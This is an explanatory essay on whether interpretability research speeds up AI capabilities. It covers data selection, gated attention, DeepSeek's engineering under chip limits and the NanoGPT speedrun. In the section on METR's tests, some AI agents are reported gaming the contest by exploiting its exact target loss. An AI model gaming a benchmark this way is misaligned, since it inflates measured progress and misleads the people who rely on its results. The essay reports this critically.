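score = (loss with heads off − normal loss) / normal loss

A document with a normal loss of 2.0 and a loss of 2.6 without the heads would score 0.3. The researchers compared scores only within a subject area, because code and ordinary prose have very different losses. The top 20% of documents contained 73 billion of the 241 billion tokens in the collection.

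They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The first used the whole collection, which an education classifier had already filtered. The second used the same collection plus a second copy of the high-scoring documents. Averaged over many benchmarks, the second model scored 45.26 and the first scored 44.51. The second model did 2.7 points better on grade-school maths problems and 3.5 points better on a coding test, but more than a point worse on several tests of common sense.

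The gain is small, but it took little extra compute. Two passes of the small model over the collection take about 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 3% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter run. The experiments don't include a model trained on a second copy of the documents a text classifier scored highest, so the gain might come from the retrieval heads or simply from repeating better-than-average text. On educational web pages, the frequent words in the classifier's and the retrieval heads' top picks overlapped by 88%, so a classifier would probably have captured much of the effect there. On Python code the overlap was only 41%, and the retrieval heads tended to select longer documents with detailed problem statements. The ByteDance researchers tested models only up to 7 billion parameters and don't mention a released product trained this way.

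Other researchers select training data with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity using a small number of active "features", many of which people can interpret. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trained one on the final-layer activity of Llama 3.1 8B, recorded over 10 billion tokens. It then used the features to choose a varied set of examples for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. *FineScope* (2025) used such features to find documents about a particular subject, then used those documents to shrink a model and retrain it for that subject.

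A criterion for choosing training data that relies on features can change when the features change. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh and Mathai (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model with different amounts of data and checked how many features had a close match in one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% did after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders often became good at reconstructing the model's activity well before their features stabilized. A developer could therefore retrain an autoencoder that looked accurate and end up choosing different training data.

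### Black-box filters

Text classifiers do the same job without looking inside the model. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes the recipe behind DCLM, a widely used open dataset. Researchers train a simple program called fastText on examples of good and ordinary documents, and it learns to tell them apart by their words and short phrases. They then score every document with it and keep as many of the top-scoring ones as they want. fastText runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, so it barely competes with training for compute. UltraFineWeb, another open dataset, was also filtered with a trained text classifier.

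These filters can rely on surprisingly shallow features. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "Describe" were among the words that most raised a document's score in DCLM's classifier. In effect, the classifier favours web pages that resemble the question-and-answer examples developers use in later training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) targeted benchmarks explicitly. It ranked a sample of documents by similarity to benchmark questions, trained fastText to predict which would land in the top 10%, and kept only the best-scoring tenth of the text.

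The choice of classifier matters more than anything researchers have so far gained from model internals. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) includes results for two models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The model trained on DCLM scored 53.4 on MMLU. The other scored 42.9, or 10.5 points lower, after training on FineWeb-Edu, whose makers trained their classifier on a language model's ratings of educational value. At almost the same model size and training budget, retrieval heads added 1.4 points on the same test. The comparison is rough, since the datasets also differ in size and the 1.4 points were gained on data that was already well filtered.

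Classifiers are still improving too. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) used a language model to judge pairs of documents, then trained a less compute-intensive rater to imitate its judgements. Every version that replaced the FineWeb-Edu portion of a training mixture with text chosen by the rater outperformed the original, though each had only one run.

Matlin and colleagues accept that influence methods have to beat filters like these. They propose a comparison in which rival methods get as much extra compute, for more training or more trial mixtures, as was used to discover the influence-based criterion. They say their position fails if criteria found through influence don't win on unseen text in this comparison. That is the right test, and nobody seems to have run it yet. The best argument for influence methods is that classifiers can make errors that their own scores don't reveal. Matlin and colleagues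 cite several studies in which the text that classifiers rated highly did not turn out to be the text that helped the model.

### Steering what a model learns

Influence scores have been more clearly successful at reducing an unwanted behaviour. IF-GUIDE, a 2025 method by Coalson, Bae and colleagues, makes models less likely to produce toxic text. Matlin and colleagues use it as their main example of how knowing why data matters can change the result.

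Coalson and colleagues started with a model of 160 million parameters trained on a billion tokens, and scored each document by its influence on toxic output. Simply removing the worst documents did not work. Dropping the worst 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text.

They found that the scores were so unhelpful because only some of the high-scoring documents contained toxic passages. Others scored highly because they shared common words like "the" with the toxic prompts, or because of a single odd token in harmless text. The researchers removed the effect of common words by subtracting the influence that the same text had on harmless prompts. They also looked for tight clusters of high-scoring tokens instead of whole documents. During training, they penalised the model for learning from those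 clusters, which made up about 2% of all tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in models of up to a billion parameters, and ordinary fluency stayed about as good as before. Scores from the smallest model also worked for the larger ones.

This is steering for safety, but the same procedure could strengthen a skill if f measured that skill. Matlin and colleagues warn that a map from data to abilities could help someone concentrate harmful skills or poison a training set. They also note that Coalson and colleagues tested the scores only on the collection of text the scores came from, and didn't show that the scores beat a low-compute classifier that flags toxic tokens, once the compute needed to calculate influence is included.

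### From induction heads to hybrid models

Interpretability has influenced the design of models as well as their data. The best-known case began with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. When a word appears for a second time, an induction head finds its first appearance and copies the word that followed. For example, if "Dr Okafor" appears in a story, the head makes "Okafor" a likely continuation when "Dr" appears again.

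Attention heads compare each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by compressing everything they have read into a summary of fixed size, which takes far less computation for long texts but makes it harder to recover an exact detail. In December 2022 a team published H3, a state space design for language. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a discussion on an AI safety forum, the team drew on research on induction heads to sketch how a small attention model looks up a stored item. The paper on Hyena, a later design that builds on H3, also credits interpretability research.

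Neither design displaced the transformer, and people who argue about publishing interpretability research have drawn opposite conclusions from that. But models that mix the two kinds of layer have since become common. According to *dQwen3.5* (2026), Alibaba's 2026 Qwen3.5 model family has three recurrent layers, which also keep a fixed-size summary, for every attention layer.

Mixing full attention with other kinds of layers improved benchmark scores in the developer's own tests. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen team (2026) trained three versions of a mixture-of-experts model on the same 480 billion tokens. Each version had 25 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion were active for each token. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.87 over nine benchmarks. Replacing three-quarters of those layers with a kind of attention that takes less compute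 and covers only nearby text raised the average to 51.15, and replacing them with recurrent layers raised it to 53.81.

Research on induction heads contributed little to this. The Qwen team's recurrent layer came from separate work on faster attention. The team kept some full attention because a fixed-size summary can't retrieve earlier tokens exactly, the weakness the H3 team was working on. Interpretability helped to describe that weakness, but the Qwen team chose the proportions by running ablations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such models, describes an equal mix as wasting memory and a mix of seven recurrent layers to one full-attention layer as losing recall.

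### From attention sinks to gated attention

A second line of research has had more effect on large models. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks, a few tokens, usually at the very start of a text, that receive a huge share of a model's attention although they carry little information. Sinks probably arise because the weights that a transformer's attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing useful must still put its weight somewhere. If it puts weight s on a token that contributes almost nothing, the contribution from all other tokens shrinks to 1 − s of its full strength, so the sink controls how strong the head's output is.

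That explanation had practical uses. A model reading an endless stream has to discard old tokens to save memory, but discarding the sink wrecks its output, so Xiao and colleagues always kept the first few tokens. In image models, researchers found that unimportant patches were also acting as sinks, so they added blank "register" tokens to do this instead. Potts credits this improvement to interpretability. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned sink, so real tokens don't have to act as one.

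In 2025 the Qwen team tried adding a volume control to attention directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied a head's output Y by a gate that depends on the current token X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here W is a table of learned weights, σ maps each result to a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The team compared more than 30 variants of the gate's position and form, and also tried adding parameters in more conventional ways. The table shows results for a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active, trained on 400 billion tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction of text.

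| Change to the model | Parameters added (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| More key and value heads | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78 |
| More query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| More experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| One gate for each head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| A gate for every channel of each head | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |

The gates beat every conventional way of adding parameters, even when the gates added far fewer. They also made training more stable. When the team doubled the learning rate, the size of each training step, a deeper model with 1.7 billion parameters did much worse without gates, while the gated version kept working and slightly improved on several tests. After the team extended the models to read texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 on a test of finding information in such texts, compared with 31.65 for the ungated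 one.

With gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. But the team found the best gate by comparing variants and explained it afterwards, so this was mostly black-box search. Further tests supported the explanation. With a gate that could only close halfway, attention still concentrated on the first token, and the perplexity gain was a little under half as large. The team soon put gates in Qwen3-Next, one of its released models.

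### A gate designed from an explanation

The clearest case of understanding coming before improvement is the team's next paper, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They studied the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In every model they examined, a few fixed positions in the list held far larger numbers than the rest for almost every token. They called these residual sinks and proposed that they also work as a volume control.

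The control works through a standard step that divides all the numbers by their typical size (the root mean square). If the numbers are 1, 1, 1, 1, the typical size is 1 and nothing changes. If the first number becomes 20, the typical size rises to about 10, and the other three shrink to about 0.1. The model then has to get rid of the outlier itself, and the researchers found that it does so with a learned multiplier applied to each position after the division. These multipliers are usually close to 1, but the outlier's was as low as 0.004.

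If the explanation was right, removing the outliers without replacing their function should hurt training, and it did. When the researchers capped the numbers at 100, training collapsed, and when they replaced the dividing step with one that treats each number separately, the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. Supplying the function directly should also make the outliers unnecessary. When the researchers added a small gate, called GatedNorm, after the dividing step, the outliers shrank and the loss improved slightly.

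The explanation also accounted for an old puzzle about why SwiGLU, the activation function developers prefer, scores better than the simpler GLU. SwiGLU produces larger outliers. Without any gates, GLU's loss was 0.011 higher than SwiGLU's, but it was 0.003 lower once GatedNorm and gated attention did the rescaling.

GatedNorm's benefit held in larger models that already had gated attention. In a model with 24 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, trained on 500 billion tokens, it raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79. One maths test accounted for more than a third of that gain, and the average gain without it is about 1.4 points. The gate slowed these models by less than 3%. It also made them cheaper to run by reducing outliers, which make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision. At 4-bit precision, the gated model scored 53.43, still higher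 than the ungated model at 16 bits.

The Qwen team then used GatedNorm in a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters (6 billion active) and reads its four parallel residual streams through a gate of this kind. The team reports that the full training run had no sudden jumps in loss, and that a test of the gate on its own confirmed it as an important reason. It also says the model beats a predecessor more than three times its size on eight of fourteen benchmarks, with about a ninth of the training compute. That comparison reflects every change the team made, including a better training procedure and large lookup tables, so the gate's share of the gains is unknown.

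The Qwen team also reached the same design without the explanation. It tried many ways of reading the four streams, kept whatever improved the loss or the benchmark scores, and ended up with a formula that it recognised as GatedNorm applied to a wider stream. In a separate comparison on an ordinary single-stream model, GatedNorm lowered the loss by 0.002, much less than most other changes the team tested.

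All the performance figures for GatedNorm come from the company that sells the models, but the underlying effect has wider support. Bondarenko and colleagues showed in 2023 that gates reduce attention sinks in older language and image models, and OpenAI's learned sinks address the same problem in a different way.

Studying the new model's internals didn't always lead to improvements. The team noticed that each layer relied mainly on two of the four streams, so it tried letting layers read only those two, which would have reduced memory traffic. Scores hardly changed during pre-training but fell clearly after post-training, so the team dropped the idea. The team also noticed that the gates keep the numbers in the stream small, which let it store them in 8 bits instead of 16. This halved the data moved, with almost no loss of quality.

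### Gains that would matter in a chip shortage

If chips ran short, the improvements that would gain the most value are those that reduce the compute needed to run models. A model that works well at 4 bits needs fewer chips to serve customers, which leaves more for research. The study of internals also has its best record in this area, because outliers were known to hinder low precision and researchers had to learn what they did before they could remove them safely.

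Gated attention would keep its value too, since it doesn't seem to depend on larger and larger training runs. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity by 1.3% after 400 billion tokens and by 0.8% after 3.5 trillion. The two runs used different settings, so the decline may not be real, but the advantage shows no sign of growing with scale. The added training stability would be worth more if developers couldn't afford to repeat a failed run, and less if runs stopped getting bigger and developers didn't need more aggressive settings.

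Data selection also works in small runs, but classifiers that need little compute already provide most of the benefit, and influence functions use scarce compute to compete with them. Internal signals have a better chance of helping if text runs short before compute does, because discarding text then does harm. Hua and colleagues kept all the text and showed their model the documents it rated best roughly six times and the rest three times. A classifier could also choose which documents to repeat, so their method would still need to be compared with one.

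It remains unclear whether understanding saves experiments. At six operations per active parameter per token, each 15-billion-parameter run in the gated attention work took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so 30 of them would take about 2 × 10²³, as much as the most compute-intensive innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The runs reported for GatedNorm total about 9 × 10²², or about half as much. That fits the idea that an explanation narrows the search, but GatedNorm borrowed the form of its gate from the earlier work, which had already done much of the searching. More than half of the GatedNorm compute was used to confirm the idea in larger models, and the explanation did not reduce that part.

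## What developers do when compute is scarce

Some developers already work with much less compute than the leaders, and their choices are a rough test of whether scarcity makes people study model internals. US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips since 2022. People who compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware face an even stricter limit. The test is rough because both groups can borrow ideas from laboratories that kept scaling.

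### DeepSeek under export controls

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of how it builds models with limited hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That year DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with less than half the bandwidth between chips.

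Latent attention reduces the memory a model needs when it writes. The model stores a record of every earlier token so that its attention heads can use it without repeating the calculation. These records fill a chip's memory when texts are long or many customers use the model at once. DeepSeek-V2, released in 2024, compressed each record into a shorter list of numbers. DeepSeek chose this design through ablations. Its test models performed slightly better with latent attention than with full attention, and worse with the usual shortcut, which makes several heads share one record.

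DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the company's two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. Most layers have one expert that every token uses and 384 small experts from which a router picks six. DeepSeek also used ablations to choose many small experts over a few large ones, but making the design run fast took systems engineering. The experts sit on different chips, so the model constantly sends tokens back and forth. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that the model does 6,144 arithmetic operations for each byte sent, so a chip doing 1,000 trillion operations a second needs only about 163 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, provided it can calculate and communicate at the same time. They wrote software that does this, and it ran models 1.5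 to 1.73 times faster than strong alternatives. They tested it on chips from Nvidia and the Chinese company Huawei.

Low-precision training is systems engineering too. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, where most developers used 16-bit ones, after checking that the loss in test runs stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. For V4, it used 4-bit numbers for the experts' parameters, which halves the memory they need but doesn't speed up the arithmetic on today's chips.

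Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens. About half the layers in the larger V4 model merge the records of every four tokens into one, and a small scoring network then selects the 1,024 merged records most relevant to the current token. The other layers merge the records of every 128 tokens and use all the merged records. Every layer also uses the most recent 128 tokens unmerged. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer selects from 250,000 merged records, and the second uses about 7,800. At this length, the model needs 27% of the arithmetic per new token that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needed, and 10% of the memory for records.

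Research on model internals contributed to this work. In *Native Sparse Attention*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek describe plotting a trained model's attention scores before designing an earlier version. They saw that neighbouring tokens tended to get similar scores, so they designed attention that selects whole blocks of text. V4 also has a learned attention sink, an idea DeepSeek credits to Xiao and colleagues and to OpenAI.

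DeepSeek relied more on mathematics than on observation to keep training stable. V4 passes information between layers in four parallel residual streams, which each layer mixes using a small table of weights. If the mixing strengthened the signal by 10% at every layer, the signal would be more than 300 times as strong after 61 layers. DeepSeek therefore requires the weights in each row and column of the table to be non-negative and add up to 1, which makes such growth impossible. This reasoning applies to any network of this shape, whatever it has learned.

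DeepSeek also fixed problems it didn't understand. Sudden jumps in the loss during training always came with outliers in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This adds about 20% to training time, so DeepSeek switches it on only after a jump. The other was to suppress the outliers directly. DeepSeek's researchers say that why these remedies work is still "an open question". The Qwen team's training collapsed when it capped a different kind of outlier, and DeepSeek learned that its own method of suppressing outliers was safe by trying it.

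DeepSeek therefore responded to scarcity mainly with engineering and ablation, and to a lesser extent by studying what attention heads do. Other Chinese companies made more use of interpretability. ByteDance used retrieval heads to select data, and Alibaba designed GatedNorm from an explanation of residual sinks. It is unclear whether scarcity pushed them towards this work, because American laboratories publish little about how they train their best models and may be doing similar work in private.

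### How far behind DeepSeek is, and why

At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is half the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier. It is about a fiftieth of Grok 4's, although the Grok 4 figure also includes reinforcement learning.

The gap in capability is much smaller. DeepSeek estimates from reasoning benchmarks that V4 is 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download their parameters, so this is also a rough estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

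DeepSeek is three years behind in training compute but only about half a year behind in capability, so it must have gained a lot from something else. Better algorithms and data explain part of the gain, but DeepSeek also benefits from other companies' compute. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, and Anthropic made a similar accusation in 2026. Copying published methods helps too. If scaling slowed everywhere, the followers would have less to copy, and the leaders would have to find more of their gains themselves.

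DeepSeek may also have more hardware than export rules suggest. Press reports have described Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and Chinese companies have been able to rent chips in data centres abroad. This doesn't affect the 10²⁵ FLOP estimate, which is based on the model's size and training data, but nobody outside the company knows how much compute it has for experiments. If it has plenty, its reliance on ablation is weak evidence of what a developer would do without enough chips to run ablations. Any company that sells access to a model also benefits from lower running costs, so DeepSeek might have done much of this work even without export controls.

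### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a cleaner test because contestants can't get around its hardware limit. They train a model with about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses eight H100 chips, and the fastest time wins. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

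METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by April 2026 according to where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and invented ideas 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, directly borrowed ideas supplied over half of the improvement and inventions about a seventh. METR judged most of the gains to be fairly shallow. For example, one contestant got a 30% speed-up largely by switching to a newly released software library. Borrowing was most common early on, when contestants were catching up with published research. After January 2025, a third of the records came from inventions.

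The most influential invention was Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). Training often changes a network strongly in a few directions and barely in others. Muon evens this out, so an update with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions would have a strength of about 1 in each. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Muon came from mathematics about weight updates, not from studying what a trained network had learned.

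Other winning changes did come from looking inside the model. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by a leading contestant, lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each saved. Several attention heads had become "previous-token heads", which only look one token back. Attention is an inefficient way to do this, so the contestant added a tiny component that mixes a little of each token into the next, saving about 1.5 seconds. A gate that reduces attention sinks saved another half a second. The contestant also studied how the model perfectly predicted an odd web address the second time it appeared, which led to letting some layers look further back after training.

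The 16 estimates add up to 28 seconds. The component for previous tokens, the gate and all the changes to how far back layers can look account for 6 of those seconds, or about a fifth. Adding two changes with a weaker link to model internals raises the share to about a third. One removed the layer that mattered least in an ablation, and the other let the model subtract some of its earlier computation before predicting. Pure engineering, such as faster ways to move data between chips, also supplied about a third. These are one person's estimates for one stretch of the contest, but they are among the few direct estimates of how much looking inside a model contributes when compute is fixed.

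*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that changes to the model's design made the largest contribution over the whole contest, and that almost all the gains came from doing fewer operations. Faster software accounted for only about a 1.1-fold improvement. The contest started from code that was already fast, so this small figure doesn't necessarily conflict with DeepSeek's heavy investment in engineering. Gundlach also points out that much engineering work makes larger models possible without making small ones cheaper to train.

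None of the speedrun's improvements clearly gets more valuable with scale. The gains were slightly larger in models of 124 million parameters than in models of 1.5 billion, so a developer whose training runs had stopped growing could use many of the improvements immediately. Gundlach estimates that better algorithms at this scale have cut the compute needed about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. For 2019 to 2023, that trend implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the ablation experiments he ran with colleagues imply only 2.85-fold. He suspects that part of the difference comes from tricks that work only on this small benchmark, and that the ablation experiments also missed some real innovations.

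The improvements do help outside the contest. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher whose GPT-2 code the contest started from, estimates that matching GPT-2's benchmark score now costs about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019 (Willison 2026). Many of the improvements in Karpathy's code came from the speedrun. Cheaper computing also contributed. Gundlach estimates that the price of an operation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024.

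### Two ways of finding a record

METR (2026) interviewed two of the most successful contestants for a study published in July. One, with 18 records, mostly looked at the trained model's weights and the text used to test it until he found something odd, such as a weight that had gone to zero. He then formed a hypothesis and tested it, usually running one experiment at a time on a single chip. The other, with eight records, read papers, implemented promising ideas and tuned them.

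The first contestant spent about $3,000 on computing, or roughly $170 a record, while the second spent at least $375 a record. This fits the idea that studying a model can replace experiments, though two people are a tiny sample and their records differ in size. Studying the model also took a lot of time, as the first contestant spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, in addition to the work on each record.

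Looking inside the model didn't always produce gains faster than trial and error. One 0.7% improvement took about 25 hours, 20 of which went into studying the test text and the behaviour of attention heads. That is about 36 hours per 1%, more than twice the average of the six records the contestants described. The largest of the six, a 3.1% improvement, took about 28 hours and came from trying some 30 ideas with almost no theory. Both contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That may be true only because each test run takes a few minutes, whereas a developer of large models can't test 30 ideas on one machine over a holiday.

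### Automated search on the same problem

METR also tested how far AI agents could get by themselves. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to cut the training time by 1%. It then had agents running on six AI models start from a record set in March 2026, each with 32 H100 chips and a budget of up to about $10,000.

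Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. The other four models had horizons of between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, ended with a confirmed improvement of about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work should buy about 4%. Its $3,300 horizon corresponds to a 1.3% improvement, so it made most of its gains in the first third of its budget and only about 0.2 percentage points after that. METR found that the newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with a roughly similar gain from each doubling, so each further 1% was much more expensive than the last.

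These horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if people could achieve 1% for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR thinks its ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures.

The agents mostly did black-box search. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different settings for the length and timing of training. The contest's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up, and 60% of Opus 4.8's, came from changes worth accepting. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models than people's contributions. Some changes exploited the exact target loss, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was almost low enough. Cunningham and colleagues warn more generally that AI systems could get better at optimising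 research benchmarks without improving at broader work.

The maintainer's favorite change came from GPT-5.5, which timed each training step, noticed that loading data was slow, and rewrote that part. An AI agent that helped set an earlier record discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Both discoveries came from finding out what the system was doing before changing it, though neither needed interpretability in the usual sense.

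Another company, Prime Intellect, gave automated search much more compute. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents worked on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. The best agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. At $2 an hour, the chips alone would have cost about $28,000.

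The agents reached this result largely by combining published optimizers. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the starting point. They also tended to keep adding components without checking whether the old ones still helped. In one case, removing the harmful components and retuning saved about 20 steps. Prime Intellect, which is developing tools for automated research, describes its tests as informal and the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

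Black-box search is therefore less competitive with understanding when chips are scarce. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, and the rest went on running the agents, which also takes chips. If the price of computing doubled, the agents' costs would roughly double too, while the costs of a contestant studying a model on one chip would hardly change. The agents spent $7,000 to $9,000 on experiments to match one or two human contributions, at least 20 times what the contestant who studied weights spent on each record. METR thinks a better setup would use far fewer experiments but doubts that the agents would then get much further.

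Agents are improving quickly, though. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made no progress on this task, while models released less than a year later made real progress. If agents learned to inspect a network before running experiments, human insight would lose much of its advantage. Understanding would then be easier to obtain, so it could contribute more to capability gains in absolute terms, even if interpretability researchers played little part.

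### After transistors stopped shrinking so fast

The computer industry has been through a similar slowdown. For decades, programs got faster without anyone rewriting them because manufacturers kept fitting smaller transistors onto chips. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued that as this progress ends, further gains will have to come from better software, better algorithms and more specialised hardware. To illustrate the gains from better software, they took a program that multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 tables of numbers and rewrote it step by step for the same computer.

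| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,553 | 1× |
| Java | 2,373 | 11× |
| C | 543 | 47× |
| Work split across 18 processor cores | 69.8 | 366× |
| Calculation reordered to keep data close to the processor | 3.80 | 6,727× |
| Several numbers processed at once | 1.10 | 23,224× |
| Instructions written for this particular processor | 0.41 | 62,806× |

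The program's running time fell from seven hours to less than half a second. Most of the gains required knowledge of how the machine works, such as how long the processor waits for data from memory. That knowledge had been available for years, but programmers had little reason to use it while the next chip would speed up their code anyway. When chip improvements slowed, such work became more worthwhile, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. If AI developers reacted the same way, insights into networks that they now ignore could start to contribute more in absolute terms.

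The comparison overstates the potential of interpretability for two reasons. People designed the processor and wrote manuals for it, whereas nobody designed the internal workings of a trained network, and researchers are still learning the basics. The Python program was also extremely inefficient, so it had more room for improvement than the carefully optimised code that AI developers use. Leiserson and colleagues expected software gains to be uneven and to shrink as people explored each problem more thoroughly. Their final program already ran at about 40% of the processor's peak speed, so the same multiplication method could run at most 2.5 times faster on that processor.

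## How a slowdown changes the case for interpretability research

AI safety researchers have argued about capability spillover since at least 2023, and most of them assumed that compute would keep growing. Only some of their arguments hold up without that assumption.

### Researchers who worry about spillover

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that no general rule can settle which findings to release, because the decision depends on how much a finding helps make AI safe compared with how much it helps make AI stronger. They recommended "differential publishing", in which researchers first show work that could make AI much stronger to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely.

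They accepted that detailed study of networks had produced very few capability gains, and that most advances had come from broad insights combined with trial and error. This didn't reassure them, because they expected interpretability to become useful for safety and for capabilities at about the same rate. The lack of gains might only mean that the field was too immature to help with either. They also expected a few publications to account for most of the effect, so releasing five minor findings without harm is little evidence about what a major one would do.

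The researchers consulted disagreed. One, named only as Lucius, thought that reliable safety work would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any automatic training. He expected such understanding to improve AI massively, because today's designs came mostly from guesswork and are probably nowhere near the best that the same hardware and data allow. If he is right, a breakthrough in understanding would produce large gains even if compute stopped growing, and the usual reply to the spillover worry would fail whether or not scaling slowed. No one is close to that level of understanding, so it is hard to say how likely he is to be right.

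Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, supports interpretability research but doesn't want all of it to stay public. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that, if he could coordinate everyone, he would build a large community whose members shared findings only with each other and promised not to use them to build stronger AI. In 2023 he thought the field wasn't yet close to dangerous insights and would grow faster in the open. He also expected that it would find serious capability improvements before it was good enough to matter for safety, and would have to go private before finding them.

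A slowdown would bring that moment closer even if interpretability didn't improve. If compute grows fourfold a year, an insight that makes training 1.3 times as efficient matches the gain from a little over two months of ordinary scaling, so publishing it changes little. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, the same insight matches almost eight months of scaling. A researcher who judged in 2023 that such a finding was harmless would need to reconsider.

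### Researchers who see little spillover

Chan himself made one of the best-known arguments on the other side, in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the forum post about the H3 model. He wrote that several teams had credited interpretability for an advance, but as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models scaled up. He thought the bitter lesson applied to almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks. He still didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything, because a single advance that did last could have a very large effect.

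Attention is an obvious exception, and three more came up in the discussion under his comment: residual connections (which let each layer add to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it), layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside the network), and better ways of representing word order. All are simple, general, and useful in models of any size, and none contains knowledge about language.

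Mamba, a successor to H3, trained about as efficiently as the transformers of its day and needed far less compute to generate text. Chan later thought this weakened his argument that such designs were very unlikely to improve the best models. Mamba's designers also cited the work on induction heads, but Chan still gave interpretability little of the credit, because people had been testing new designs on small artificial tasks long before anyone described induction heads. His argument looks weaker still now that Alibaba's released models use both recurrent layers and gated attention.

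Others in these debates think transparency research has almost no effect on capabilities. One of them proposed measuring the effect by applying a technique to a model, then recording both its general test scores and its score on a safety task, such as detecting a planted hidden trigger. If only the safety score improves, the technique has no spillover. This is a good test of a tool, but it can't detect a finding that inspires someone else to design a new network, which is how H3 came about. It also misses any influence on how engineers think. Some researchers believe interpretability has shaped the intuitions of a generation of engineers, as a good textbook would, while others who build models say their most useful intuitions came from elsewhere.

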